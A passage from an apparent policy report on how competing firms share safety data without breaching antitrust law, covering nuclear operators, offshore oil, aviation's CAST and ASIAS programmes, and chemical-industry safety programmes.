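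INPO includes every operator, so it could not defend its exchange by citing a small market share. But the rest of the Department's reasoning in the STARS letter would have applied fairly well to INPO when most utilities had exclusive territories. INPO does not buy or sell electricity, and its rules keep members' cost and marketing data out of the exchange.

### Plant owners that compete

The Utilities Service Alliance told the Department in 1996 that economic developments were forcing nuclear utilities to cut costs to remain competitive with other power producers. Federal rules had begun to open transmission lines to rival generators, and some states later let customers choose their supplier. Many plants passed to companies that had no captive customers and sold their power on wholesale markets. According to the FTC, utilities owned less than 60% of the country's generating capacity by 2012.

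Some members of INPO became direct competitors. In December 2011, about six months before the STARS letter, the Justice Department sued to stop a merger between Exelon and Constellation, which both had interests in nuclear plants. Its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2011) records the allegation that the merger would substantially lessen competition in wholesale electricity. The Department's reassurance in the STARS letter about seven scattered operators in the West and Midwest would not have applied to these two companies.

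Operating data can be worth money in such a market. When a large reactor shuts down unexpectedly, the market operator has to replace its output with more expensive power, and the price may rise. A company that owns gas plants nearby could profit from knowing how long the repair will take. The NRC publishes the power level of every reactor daily, so the shutdown soon becomes public, but a detailed account of the fault might help a competitor estimate when the reactor will restart.

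INPO acknowledged in 2007 that its members were "now in competition in certain areas". It said they had reaffirmed its mission throughout deregulation and still agreed on the need to share operating information. By 2026 INPO was also collecting more standardised data. Place told Gallier that every plant had been reporting the same data for about three years, including its power history for the month, and that members could compare their performance with that of the rest of the industry.

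The sharing thus continued after losing some of the protection that exclusive territories had given it. That is encouraging for competitive industries, but INPO had operated for nearly two decades before its members began to compete. By then they had agreed on standards, become used to inspections and seen their plants run better. Companies that compete from the beginning would first have to build that trust. Many reactors also still belong to utilities with exclusive territories and regulated rates.

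### The start-ups of 2026

A new group of reactor companies is now deciding whether to join INPO. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported in April that nine companies were taking part in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, and that only one, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's supplier programme. The supplier programme is open to companies that design, build or service plants, and is separate from the full membership that operators hold. INPO had signed nondisclosure agreements with seven more companies and was in early talks with another five, but had not yet spoken to some of the companies in the pilot.

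Only Oklo said it hoped to join the supplier programme, possibly within the year. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not settled how it would oversee very small reactors. Deep Fission and Last Energy left the possibility open, and the other four either did not reply or did not state their plans. Scott Morris, a consultant who used to work for the NRC, told Camacho that newcomers tend to question any expense that does not contribute directly to profit, and have not seen first-hand how INPO makes plants more reliable.

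None of the companies gave antitrust as a reason for staying out, but competition itself may still discourage them. Established utilities mostly share lessons about operating reactors that others designed, and they lose little by describing a faulty pump. A start-up's design is the product it hopes to sell, and a report on a prototype's failure could reveal the design's flaws to rivals and investors. When Gallier asked whether competition between developers was complicating cooperation, Place said it was understandable that they wanted to protect their intellectual property, and that INPO was preparing nondisclosure agreements so that it could talk to them. Such an agreement may reassure a company's lawyers, but other companies will not be able to learn from a failure it covers unless the company later agrees to share the information.

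TerraPower, which was already in the supplier programme, went further and joined INPO. It announced its acceptance on July 21, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). TerraPower was not one of the nine companies in the pilot, so its decision is weak evidence of what they will do.

If more start-ups apply, INPO may face an antitrust question that it could mostly ignore when its members were monopolies. Some developers plan to own their plants and could end up competing with the utilities whose executives sit on INPO's board. Insurers already consult INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. A start-up that could not get insurance after INPO turned it away might bring a complaint like the one Radiant Burners brought over the gas association's seal of approval. INPO would be safer if it had written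 admission criteria and left decisions to people who do not compete with the applicant, as it already does for accreditation. So far, though, INPO has had more difficulty persuading start-ups to join than deciding which ones to admit.

### The attempt to copy INPO for offshore oil

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. *Deep Water*, the January 2011 report of the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, recommended that the oil industry create a safety institute, modeled mainly on INPO, to set standards of excellence and enforce them on its members.

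The commission recognised that oil companies use a wider range of technology than nuclear utilities, and might be reluctant to let competitors' employees inspect their operations for fear of revealing proprietary information. It answered that safety should not be proprietary, and used the phrase "Safety is not proprietary" in a chapter title.

The principle is attractive, but safety and commercial information are hard to separate in an oil well. Oil companies bid against one another for the right to drill. An honest account of why a well nearly blew out may have to describe the pressure and rock at a given depth, which could help a rival decide what to bid for the neighboring area. Nuclear utilities never had that problem. The oil industry also had no equivalent of NEIL to attach financial consequences to a bad evaluation, and a company as large as BP could largely insure itself.

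The commission also insisted that the institute be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbied for the industry and had often opposed stronger safety rules. In 2011 the American Petroleum Institute nevertheless set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation. The Center accredits the outside firms that audit companies' safety management systems, collects incident data from its members and publishes combined results. It adopted INPO's idea of learning from shared incidents, but not the regular peer inspections, the grades for chief executives or the link to a common insurer.

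In 2013 the federal offshore regulator arranged for the Bureau of Transportation Statistics to develop SafeOCS, a system through which companies and workers can report near misses in confidence. A federal law on statistical confidentiality protects the reports, so a company can describe a near miss without disclosing the details to its competitors or to the regulator that inspects it.

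## Aviation: government co-leadership and confidential data in CAST and ASIAS

American airlines have competed on fares and routes since Congress deregulated them in 1978, so they cannot use the nuclear utilities' best defence, which was that there was little competition to restrain. They still pool safety data through two linked bodies. Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) analyses the data, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) chooses safety measures. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines and runs air traffic control, helps lead both.

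In 1996 the crashes of ValuJet 592 and TWA 800 killed 340 people. In February 1997 a White House commission called for cutting the fatal accident rate by a factor of five within ten years, and the FAA and the industry set up CAST that autumn, according to the history published by ASIAS. CAST at first relied mainly on investigations of past accidents. As accidents became rarer, its members wanted to find hazards in ordinary flights before anyone died, and in October 2007 they launched ASIAS.

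### From the cockpit to the pool

Airlines contribute two main kinds of data, flight recordings and crew reports. An airliner continually records data such as its speed, altitude and flap position. Under a programme called flight operational quality assurance, the airline downloads the recordings from routine flights and looks for events such as an approach flown too fast. Crews also voluntarily report mistakes and hazards through an aviation safety action programme. At PSA Airlines, a regional carrier, a committee from the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA reviews these reports, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the January 2025 accident that killed 67 people near Washington.

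The airline gives its data to the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs a research centre for the FAA. MITRE de-identifies the data, combines it with other airlines' data and adds radar tracks, weather records and controllers' reports. By April 2011 its analysts could query recordings from 7.7 million flights and 83,000 crew reports (Rosenkrans, 2011, *No Turning Back*). The other sources matter because a flight recording rarely shows why something happened. If an aircraft leaves its assigned departure path, for example, only the radio conversation can show whether the pilot made an error or the controller approved a shortcut.

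Seven airlines joined ASIAS in 2007. It now lists 45 commercial airlines, 161 general aviation and on-demand operators, 17 helicopter operators, four manufacturers and 15 universities, among others. MITRE counts 46 airlines and says they account for over 99% of US airline operations. So ASIAS, like INPO, cannot argue that its members are too small a part of the market to affect competition.

### What members can ask, and who has to agree

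An airline joins by signing a memorandum of understanding with MITRE, not with the FAA. It keeps ownership of what it submits, and under the guiding principles of ASIAS no other member can get at that data directly. For most of the programme's life, an executive board of government and industry representatives then had to authorise each analysis. ASIAS's *Overview* lists four permitted kinds:

- directed studies, which examine one hazard in depth
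- monitoring of known risks
- checks on whether safety measures are working
- "vulnerability discovery", the search for hazards that nobody has yet identified

In vulnerability discovery, analysts might start with something that has preceded past crashes, such as an unusually steep bank, and search the recordings for flights where it happened. They do not need a theory of the cause in advance. Directed studies give working groups access to more of the raw data than members normally see, and ASIAS had completed only ten of them by 2015.

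For everyday questions, members use a web portal that shows combined results. An airline can compare its own record with the whole group's, but not with another named airline's. In *Sharing the Wealth* (Rosenkrans, 2013), Paul Morell, then head of safety at US Airways and industry co-chair of the executive board, explained that if US Airways had a problem at one airport, the portal could show whether other airlines had it too. A safety manager can usually decide from that whether to look at the airline's own training or at the airport.

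Members may not use the data for commercial, competitive, punitive or litigation purposes, according to *Peripheral Vision* (Rosenkrans, 2015). The FAA cannot see which operator a record came from or use the data to punish anyone. An FAA analyst told Rosenkrans that members had left after mergers and bankruptcies, but never because someone had misused their data.

The ban on comparisons also applies to accident investigators. In November 2012 the NTSB agreed to terms for requesting ASIAS data after an airline accident in the United States. Under those terms, it may not use non-public data to measure any contributor's performance. Suppose an airliner runs off a runway because its crew was slow to deploy the spoilers, the panels that help it to brake. The NTSB could not publish ASIAS figures comparing that crew with the industry norm. But if ice had blocked an aircraft's fuel system, the NTSB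 could probably publish figures from several airlines, because they would describe how the system behaves rather than how one airline performs. Investigators and ASIAS analysts must agree to release a finding, and the executive board must then approve it.

These rules also reduce the antitrust risk. ASIAS would nearly meet the criteria of the old safe harbour for information exchanges, since an independent third party handles the data and dozens of airlines contribute. It may also meet the requirement that data be more than three months old, though not by design. PSA told the NTSB that its submissions took three to six months to appear on the portal.

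De-identification also works less well at a hub where one airline operates most of the flights, because the combined figures for the airport are largely that airline's record. Still, a competitor would gain little from them, since airlines already publish their schedules and a count of unstable approaches can't be used to predict fares.

### How a finding becomes a safety measure

CAST has one co-chair from government and one from industry. The new industry co-chair in 2011 was a senior vice president of Delta Air Lines, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *New CAST Charter* (2011). When ASIAS finds a hazard that affects many airlines, CAST can adopt a "safety enhancement", a recommended change to equipment, training or procedures. FAA officials told Rosenkrans in 2011 that the FAA and the industry commit resources to each enhancement. For example, manufacturers commit to changing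 designs, and airlines commit to upgrading aircraft and retraining crews.

No regulation requires airlines to adopt the enhancements. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) acknowledges that airlines have wide discretion to refuse them.

The first ASIAS study, which ended in 2008, examined cockpit warnings that an aircraft was too close to the ground, and it led to three safety enhancements. At Denver, aircraft approaching parallel runways kept triggering collision alarms. ASIAS analysis contributed to a new approach path, angled three degrees away from the neighbouring runway, which was introduced in 2022 after a decade of work. *State-Industry Data Collection, Analysis and Information Sharing for Aviation Safety*, a paper that the United States helped to present to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, reports that the last 22 enhancements CAST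 had adopted by 2019 drew on information from voluntary programmes.

CAST carries more antitrust risk than the ASIAS data pool because it involves competitors agreeing on how to respond to a hazard. But unlike the carmakers' alleged agreement on emission controls, CAST urges airlines to do more about hazards and leaves each one free to refuse a recommendation, exceed it or act on it before the others.

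### What the confidentiality laws protect

Congress has passed two laws to reassure airlines that the information they give the FAA will stay confidential. The older, 49 U.S.C. 40123, enacted in 1996, bars the FAA from disclosing voluntarily provided safety information if the agency finds that disclosure would discourage people from providing it, that the information helps the agency do its job, and that withholding it is consistent with the agency's safety duties. Under a regulation, 14 CFR Part 193, the FAA normally proposes an order describing the information, takes comments and then issues the order. After that, requesters cannot get the information under the Freedom of Information Act.

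The FAA's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team Safety Enhancements* (2005) used this power to protect information about which CAST measures airlines had adopted. The FAA's *Amended Designation of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Information* (2023) expanded an earlier order on crew reports.

Congress passed the second law, 49 U.S.C. 44735, in 2012. ICAO's *Global Safety Information Management Exchange* (2024) notes that the law protects voluntary submissions under five programmes. It also protects studies prepared under ASIAS. MITRE's custody of the data is a further practical barrier to disclosure, because the Freedom of Information Act covers records held by federal agencies, and a MITRE engineer told Rosenkrans in 2015 that the FAA does not possess the ASIAS data.

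Both laws restrict disclosure by the government, but neither creates a privilege that would stop a court from ordering an airline to hand over its own files. Courts have disagreed about whether to protect crew reports anyway. In litigation over the 1995 American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, a federal court recognised a limited privilege for them. In 2008 another court refused to do so in litigation over the crash of a Comair jet at Lexington, Kentucky. The laws also would not prevent the Justice Department from demanding records from airlines or MITRE in an antitrust investigation.

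Under the 2005 order, passengers cannot find out from the FAA which airlines have adopted a CAST measure. But unlike the Indiana dentists' agreement to withhold x-rays, the order restricts only the government, and each airline remains free to disclose its own record.

### No antitrust exemption

No antitrust exemption appears to cover CAST or ASIAS. Neither confidentiality law contains one, and the FAA's 2025 notice explains at length why members need protection from disclosure but does not mention antitrust. By contrast, Congress has authorized the Department of Transportation to exempt airline agreements about international flights (49 U.S.C. 41308 and 41309), which is how members of some global alliances can set fares together.

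An FAA co-chair cannot exempt airlines from the Sherman Act. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had fixed prices argued that federal officials had known of their programme and approved. The Supreme Court held that this would not have made the companies immune, because Congress had not given those officials the power to grant immunity.

The airlines' antitrust protection comes mostly from what they share and how MITRE handles it. They also have a long-standing norm of not competing on safety, so they have less to collude about.

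### The same airlines and their fares

Airlines got into antitrust trouble when they pooled fares rather than safety data. In December 1992 the Justice Department sued the Airline Tariff Publishing Company and eight airlines, including American, Delta and United, under Section 1. The company, which a group of airlines owned, collected their fares every day and sent the combined list to airlines and to the computer systems that travel agents used.

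Travel agents needed such a list, but the Department alleged that the airlines were also using it to negotiate. An airline could file a higher fare with a "first ticket date" two weeks away. Passengers could not buy tickets at that fare until then, so the airline lost no sales by proposing it. If its competitors filed the same increase, all the airlines could let it take effect. Otherwise, the airline could postpone or withdraw it.

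The airlines also attached codes to their fares that could link one route to another. If one airline discounted a route that mattered to a competitor, the competitor could cut fares on one of the first airline's important routes and mark the cut with a matching code and an expiry date. The first airline could see that the retaliation would stop if it ended its own discount. According to the Department, the airlines reached agreements this way without meeting in person.

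United and USAir settled when the Department sued, and the other airlines settled in 1994. None admitted wrongdoing. The decrees barred the airlines from using first ticket dates and similar devices to signal to one another, but let them keep publishing the fares they were actually charging. Passengers had also brought a class action over airline pricing, which the airlines settled for cash and more than $400 million in discount coupons. Because the main cases settled, no court decided after a trial whether the exchange had broken the law.

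The airlines already had an intermediary, so one like MITRE would not have solved this problem. The fare lists named the airline and the route, and gave prices that customers could not yet pay. ASIAS data describes completed flights, omits the airline's name and contains no fares. An airline can also fix a hazard it learns of from ASIAS without waiting for its competitors, whereas a proposed fare increase was worth little unless they followed.

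### Meetings about cutting flights

Airlines sometimes have a good reason to discuss cutting flights together, even though an agreement to restrict output is close to the core of what antitrust law prohibits. When they schedule more flights at an airport than it can handle, everybody's flights run late, but an airline that cuts only its own schedule may make room for a competitor to add flights.

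Under 49 U.S.C. 41722, which Congress enacted in 2003, the Secretary of Transportation can ask airlines to meet the head of the FAA to discuss cutting flights at a severely congested airport. The FAA chairs the meeting, opens it to every scheduled airline and limits it to particular airports and hours. At least 48 hours beforehand, it gives the airlines targets for the cuts. An airline willing to cut flights must make its offer to the FAA, not to another airline, and the FAA must publish a transcript of the meeting within three business days.

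For a limited period, the law let the Secretary approve agreements between airlines about flights disrupted by bad weather and exempt those agreements from antitrust law. The rules for scheduling meetings contain no such exemption, but they make private agreements unnecessary because each airline deals only with the FAA. A court would probably be reluctant to punish airlines for following a procedure that Congress designed, but an airline that privately offered a competitor a deal would have no protection.

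The FAA used the procedure at Chicago O'Hare in 2004 and in May 2025 at Newark, where equipment failures and a shortage of controllers had caused long delays. In both cases it then issued an order limiting flights, so the final restriction came from the government.

The scheduling meetings help to separate the effect of government presence from that of subject matter. Comparing ASIAS with the fare exchange does not show which matters more, because ASIAS has both a harmless subject and officials in the room, and the fare exchange had neither. Officials also attend the scheduling meetings, but the subject there is output, and Congress still thought the airlines needed targets set in advance, one-to-one offers and a public transcript.

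The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, runs a de-identified exchange of flight data and a collection of incident reports for its members without a government co-chair. There is no well-known antitrust suit over either. That is weak evidence, for the same reasons that the clean records of other pools are, but it suggests that airlines are protected more by limiting the subject to safety than by having officials present. Where the subject carries more antitrust risk, having officials present is only a start, and their control over who says what to whom matters more.

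### What the 83 percent figure measures

CAST's best-known result is an 83% reduction in risk, but accounts differ on which measure fell. An FAA analyst told Rosenkrans in 2015 that fatality risk in American commercial aviation fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. The ASIAS history describes an 83% fall in the fatal accident rate, which CAST reported in autumn 2007. A fatal accident rate counts an accident that kills one person the same as one that kills everybody aboard, while fatality risk usually takes account of the share of people aboard who died.

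Neither account sets out the calculation. No passenger died in an accident on a scheduled American airline in 1998, so the baseline cannot be that year alone. It was presumably an average over several earlier years, which would have included the disasters of the mid-1990s. Some fall was likely after such a bad period even if nobody had done anything. The choice of 2008 as the end date also matters, because a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in February 2009 and killed 50 people.

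CAST was also only partly responsible for the fall. BoltFlight's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team (Cast)*, which summarises an FAA fact sheet, attributes it to CAST's work together with better aircraft technology and new regulations. The effects of these are hard to separate. For example, in 2000 the FAA ordered airlines to fit improved terrain-warning equipment by 2005, and CAST promoted the same equipment.

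The figure provides almost no evidence about ASIAS, which began only at the end of the period. CAST did not adopt its first measures based on ASIAS information until 2009. Better evidence for ASIAS comes from particular cases such as Denver, and perhaps from the long safe period that followed. Between the Colgan crash and January 2025, only two passengers died in accidents on scheduled U.S. airlines. Training, aircraft and regulation also kept improving in those years, so this record does not isolate the effect of pooling data either.

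### The collision near Washington

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA jet operating as American Airlines Flight 5342 collided over the Potomac River near Reagan National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. The helicopter was using Route 4, which ran along the river beneath the approach to runway 33. A helicopter flying over the east bank at the route's 200-foot limit would have passed about 75 feet below a landing aircraft, and less if it strayed over the water.

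Years of data had shown the danger of a midair collision. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the NTSB's board that one FAA system had recorded an average of 390 encounters a month in which a helicopter and an aeroplane came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. A second system showed about 66 encounters a month within 1,000 feet, and between five and six within 500 feet. Nearly half of the helicopters on Route 4 had exceeded its altitude limits at least once. Pilots and controllers had also filed more than 18 reports of close calls a year, some of which described problems that contributed to the accident.

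ASIAS had detected part of this through collision alarms near bridges to the north and south of the airport, but it had a blind spot closer to the runway. An airliner's collision-avoidance system first warns the crew of nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, tells them to climb or descend. The system suppresses these instructions near the ground, because an order to descend could be fatal. The traffic warning still sounds, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not save it in the recordings that airlines analyse. ASIAS also does not normally examine individual events.

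PSA reviewed ASIAS data every month and had not identified a heightened risk of hitting a helicopter. The pilots' and controllers' unions told the NTSB that they had not either. Nearly all the airlines contributed data to ASIAS, but it lacked data from the Army's helicopters. The controllers' union had agreements to compare reports with 35 airlines, but none with a military operator. The Army had no programme to analyse its helicopters' flight data for safety, and its reporting system contained no reports of near misses in the area.

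The FAA had fewer excuses, because it designed the helicopter routes, ran the control tower and held most of the relevant records. "The data was in their own systems," NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said, as quoted in Michigan Public's *NTSB blames deep systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026). According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, Price said the FAA had missed the pattern because it mostly reviewed encounters one at a time, to see whether anybody had broken a rule. Tower controllers had also repeatedly warned the FAA about helicopter traffic.

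Even after the accident, experts had trouble counting the close calls. In March 2025, Flying reported more than 15,000 close calls between October 2021 and December 2024, 85 of them extremely close. ASIAS had given the NTSB the first estimates, but later estimates conflicted with them, and investigators found that the industry had no standard definition of a close encounter. Without a definition, even a data pool with millions of records can lack a threshold at which someone must act.

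Antitrust law did not cause any of this, and the investigators did not blame the ban on comparing airlines. But the case shows a drawback of relying on government participation. The FAA's involvement helps protect the airlines from suspicion, but the hazard here lay largely in the FAA's own operations, and taking part in the data sharing did not lead the agency to study them.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

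The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the collision, removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025 and later removed the rest of the route. ASIAS also began a programme to modernise its analysis in 2025.

Its executive board has also become the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, with one chair from industry and one from the FAA. The team oversees CAST and similar teams for helicopters and private aviation. Members can submit a suspected hazard to a new national registry. If the team judges the hazard to be real and system-wide, it assigns CAST or another group to develop a remedy. This at least makes a specific group responsible for addressing a worrying pattern, whereas no group was responsible for the one in helicopter traffic near Washington.

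*FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) reported that on October 28, 2026, the FAA finalised an order protecting information given to the new body. The order covers hazard reports, risk assessments, meeting records and information about which measures members have adopted, and the protection can last indefinitely. It does not cover possible crimes, deliberate falsification, reckless conduct or substance abuse, and the FAA may still publish de-identified or combined findings. Like the earlier orders, it deals with disclosure, not antitrust liability.

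Acting on the data is taking longer. The NTSB made 50 recommendations in January 2026, including some on sharing and analysing data, and six months later Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, was still calling for all of them to be implemented. According to AIN's *Task Group* (2026), a National Academies committee reported in November that controllers at Reagan National had assigned no altitudes to helicopters during four days of operations it reviewed. The committee had found the same lapse in recordings from the night of the collision. The FAA's revised chart said helicopters "should" fly at the listed altitudes, which in the agency's usage makes them optional, but the Army's 2007 agreement with the FAA still treated them as mandatory.

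## Chemicals: safety cooperation among real competitors after Bhopal

Chemical companies sell to the same customers, largely on price, and juries have sometimes found that they agreed not to compete. In 2013 a jury found that Dow Chemical had conspired with other manufacturers to fix the prices of chemicals used in polyurethane foam. Dow denied it, but paid $835 million in 2016 to settle. The industry doesn't have the exclusive territories that protected nuclear utilities from competition, or a regulator that helps run its safety bodies, as the FAA does in aviation.

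The chemical industry has had two large safety programmes since the 1980s, both prompted by the Bhopal accident. Just after midnight on December 3, 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and caused a release of toxic gas. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS, 2026) puts the toll at more than 3,000 deaths and over 100,000 injuries, and some estimates of the deaths are several times higher. The chemical engineers' professional society founded CCPS the year after the accident, mainly to share technical knowledge. In 1988 the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, which also sets rules for how companies behave.

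### Guidelines and an anonymous database

CCPS is a non-profit within the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). Employees of its member companies sit on subcommittees that write guidelines on subjects such as finding the hazards in a process before building it. CCPS publishes the guidelines as books that anyone can buy. A complaint like Radiant Burners' is unlikely because a manufacturer outside CCPS can follow the same advice, and CCPS has no seal of approval to withhold from plants or products.

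Companies share accident reports through the Process Safety Incident Database, which CCPS adapted from Exxon's internal reporting system, according to Vaughan and Kelly's *CCPS Process Safety Incident Database (PSID)*. The database was meant to collect incidents that companies could learn a lot from, not to count every incident. AIChE's *Participation in PSID* says that any member company can take part, but government bodies and regulators cannot. An administrator at each company must approve its reports before they enter the database. The system then removes the company's name and address and keeps no record of them unless the company arranges otherwise.

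In its *Project Scope*, CCPS asks each participant to submit at least one incident a year. Participants may use the database only inside their own companies and need written approval to discuss its contents with anyone else. CCPS says in the participation agreement that the project "could not exist" without strict confidentiality.

The antitrust risk depends partly on what the reports contain. CCPS's *PSID Tutorial* lists the fields in the older version of the database. Required fields included a description of the incident, the lessons, the changes the company made, the chemicals and equipment involved, the country and the financial loss. The year and the state or province were optional. Neither list includes the plant's capacity, production costs, customers or restart date. As with a reactor, the restart date would be the most valuable of these to a competitor. An expert might still guess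 which plant a report came from, since only a few plants make some chemicals, but would mostly learn how a piece of equipment failed.

The database is small. Powder & Bulk Solids' *7 Chemical Process Safety Resources You Need to Bookmark Now* put it at more than 830 incidents over more than two decades, less than half of what INPO's members were reporting in a single year by 2007. The comparison is partly unfair to CCPS because INPO also collects minor equipment failures. But INPO can send a team to check what a plant has left out, while CCPS relies on what companies choose to submit. Companies may hold back for reasons other than antitrust, such as fear of lawsuits from injured workers or of revealing a secret process.

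CCPS deals with process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and sudden toxic releases. It does not cover prices or sales, or slower harms such as routine pollution and diseases caused by years of exposure to a chemical. Competitors find these slower harms harder to discuss candidly, because evidence that a product causes cancer may destroy the market for it, whereas a company that learns of a faulty valve can replace it and go on selling.

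CCPS is part of a professional society, AIChE, which helps keep its subject narrow. AIChE's own members are individual engineers, while a trade association represents companies' commercial and political interests. CCPS also has a written antitrust policy for its meetings. Professional societies are not exempt from antitrust law, though, as ASME's loss in the boiler-code case showed.

### Responsible Care and its missing penalties

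The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade association that later became the American Chemistry Council, ran the Responsible Care code. According to Jennifer Nash, who researches corporate environmental codes, associations tend to impose such codes in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. After Bhopal, the public distrusted chemical companies in general.

Members ratified the programme in October 1989. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health and safety, distribution, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers. Companies had to adopt them to belong to the association.

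The codes prescribed activities rather than results. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste but set no minimum, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled one.

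King and Lenox attribute this partly to antitrust law, which often limits the penalties competitors can impose on one another for breaking a collective agreement. They cite Ian Maitland's 1985 article on self-regulation in general, which predates Responsible Care. They do not report that the association considered a penalty and dropped it on legal advice, so the theory is plausible but has little direct evidence.

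The theory fits some penalties better than others. If members had agreed to stop supplying a company that broke the codes, it could have sued them for a group boycott, as Radiant Burners did. Expulsion was much safer, because under the rule of reason an expelled company would have struggled to show that it could not compete without membership. In 1990 only 130 of the roughly 1,500 chemical firms that King and Lenox studied belonged to the association, so most were evidently managing without it. An expelled member could still have brought a weak but expensive suit for treble damages. But the association had announced it would expel offenders, which suggests its lawyers did not think expulsion was illegal.

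There are other explanations. Executives of member companies ran the association, and it would have lost dues and political influence by expelling a company. In *Policing Pollution*, Neil Gunningham (1994) traced weaknesses in Responsible Care to problems of collective action. A company benefits from improvements in the industry's reputation even if it spent nothing on them, and it gains little by policing the others. King and Lenox observe that the association could also protect its members by changing public opinion without changing their conduct.

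INPO had no antitrust exemption, yet it put much more pressure on its members than the chemical association did. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice gave its assessment of a plant to the NRC, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. The chemical association had no comparable regulator or insurer to turn to. This comparison cannot rule out antitrust as a cause of the association's weaker pressure, because INPO's members also had less competition to restrain.

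In 2005 the association made certification by outside auditors mandatory. No change in antitrust law explains the new requirement, so antitrust law was probably not what had prevented audits earlier. Members now also report their process-safety incidents every year and score the severity of the most serious ones from 0 to 135, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Process Safety*.

### Pollution and accidents at members' plants

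King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked without penalties. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, to which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals, and followed 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

Companies with relatively high emissions were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. After the program began, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. Non-members' improvement sped up after 1990, while members improved at about the same rate as before. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period.

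This does not show that joining made a company worse. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

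Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the problem that companies choose whether to join. They studied 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, and looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of a Dow plant in New Jersey that has to cut pollution because of local pressure. That gives Dow more reason to join, and if it does, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member's plant, although nothing there has changed. The method works only if cleaning up in New Jersey does not make it cheaper to clean up in Louisiana.

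They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of reductions.

The same researchers found the opposite for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which examined 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. An accident counted if it killed at least one person or put three in hospital. To separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining, they used federal limits on certain air pollutants. A company that had to cut those pollutants anyway could join at little extra cost, and the researchers argue that the pollution-control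 equipment has no direct effect on accidents.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12, according to the researchers' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. The main estimate implies that members would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members if they had stayed out. The effect was significant only at the 10% level, the loosest that economists normally report, and the reduction in fatal accidents was not significant even at that level.

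The researchers also estimated that membership prevented 5.75 accidents per 100 plants in a narrower category, process-safety accidents and those involving breaches of the codes. Oddly, that is more than the 2.99 they estimated it prevented overall, which is possible only if other accidents increased. A simpler method, which matched members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members, gave a reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants. This seems the safer figure to rely on, and by their estimate even that reduction would save about $180 million a year.

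Both 2013 papers cover the same industry and years, so the contrast probably reflects the difference between pollution and accidents rather than the choice of companies. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest the reason is financial. A company that prevents an explosion saves on repairs, insurance and legal claims, and can often do so by getting managers to focus more on safety. Workers also want to avoid accidents. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment, and many of the chemicals in the inventory were not subject to limits, so a company that cut them might gain nothing. Measurement may also contribute to the contrast, because companies estimate their own emissions, while deaths are hard to leave out of the records.

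This explanation strengthens the case for pools that only share lessons, because a pool doesn't need to punish companies for ignoring a lesson if acting on it saves them money. Penalties matter more when the remedy mainly benefits other people, and they carry more antitrust risk than advice. But Responsible Care combined shared advice with codes, self-assessments and pressure from other executives, so the accident study cannot show how much the sharing contributed.

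Outside certification did not clearly improve matters either. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others before and after the 2005 requirement, using 821 plants, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, looked at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents. These results make it harder to blame the programme's disappointing record on pollution simply on a lack of audits, though they don't prove that certification was useless.

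### The vinyl chloride secrecy agreement

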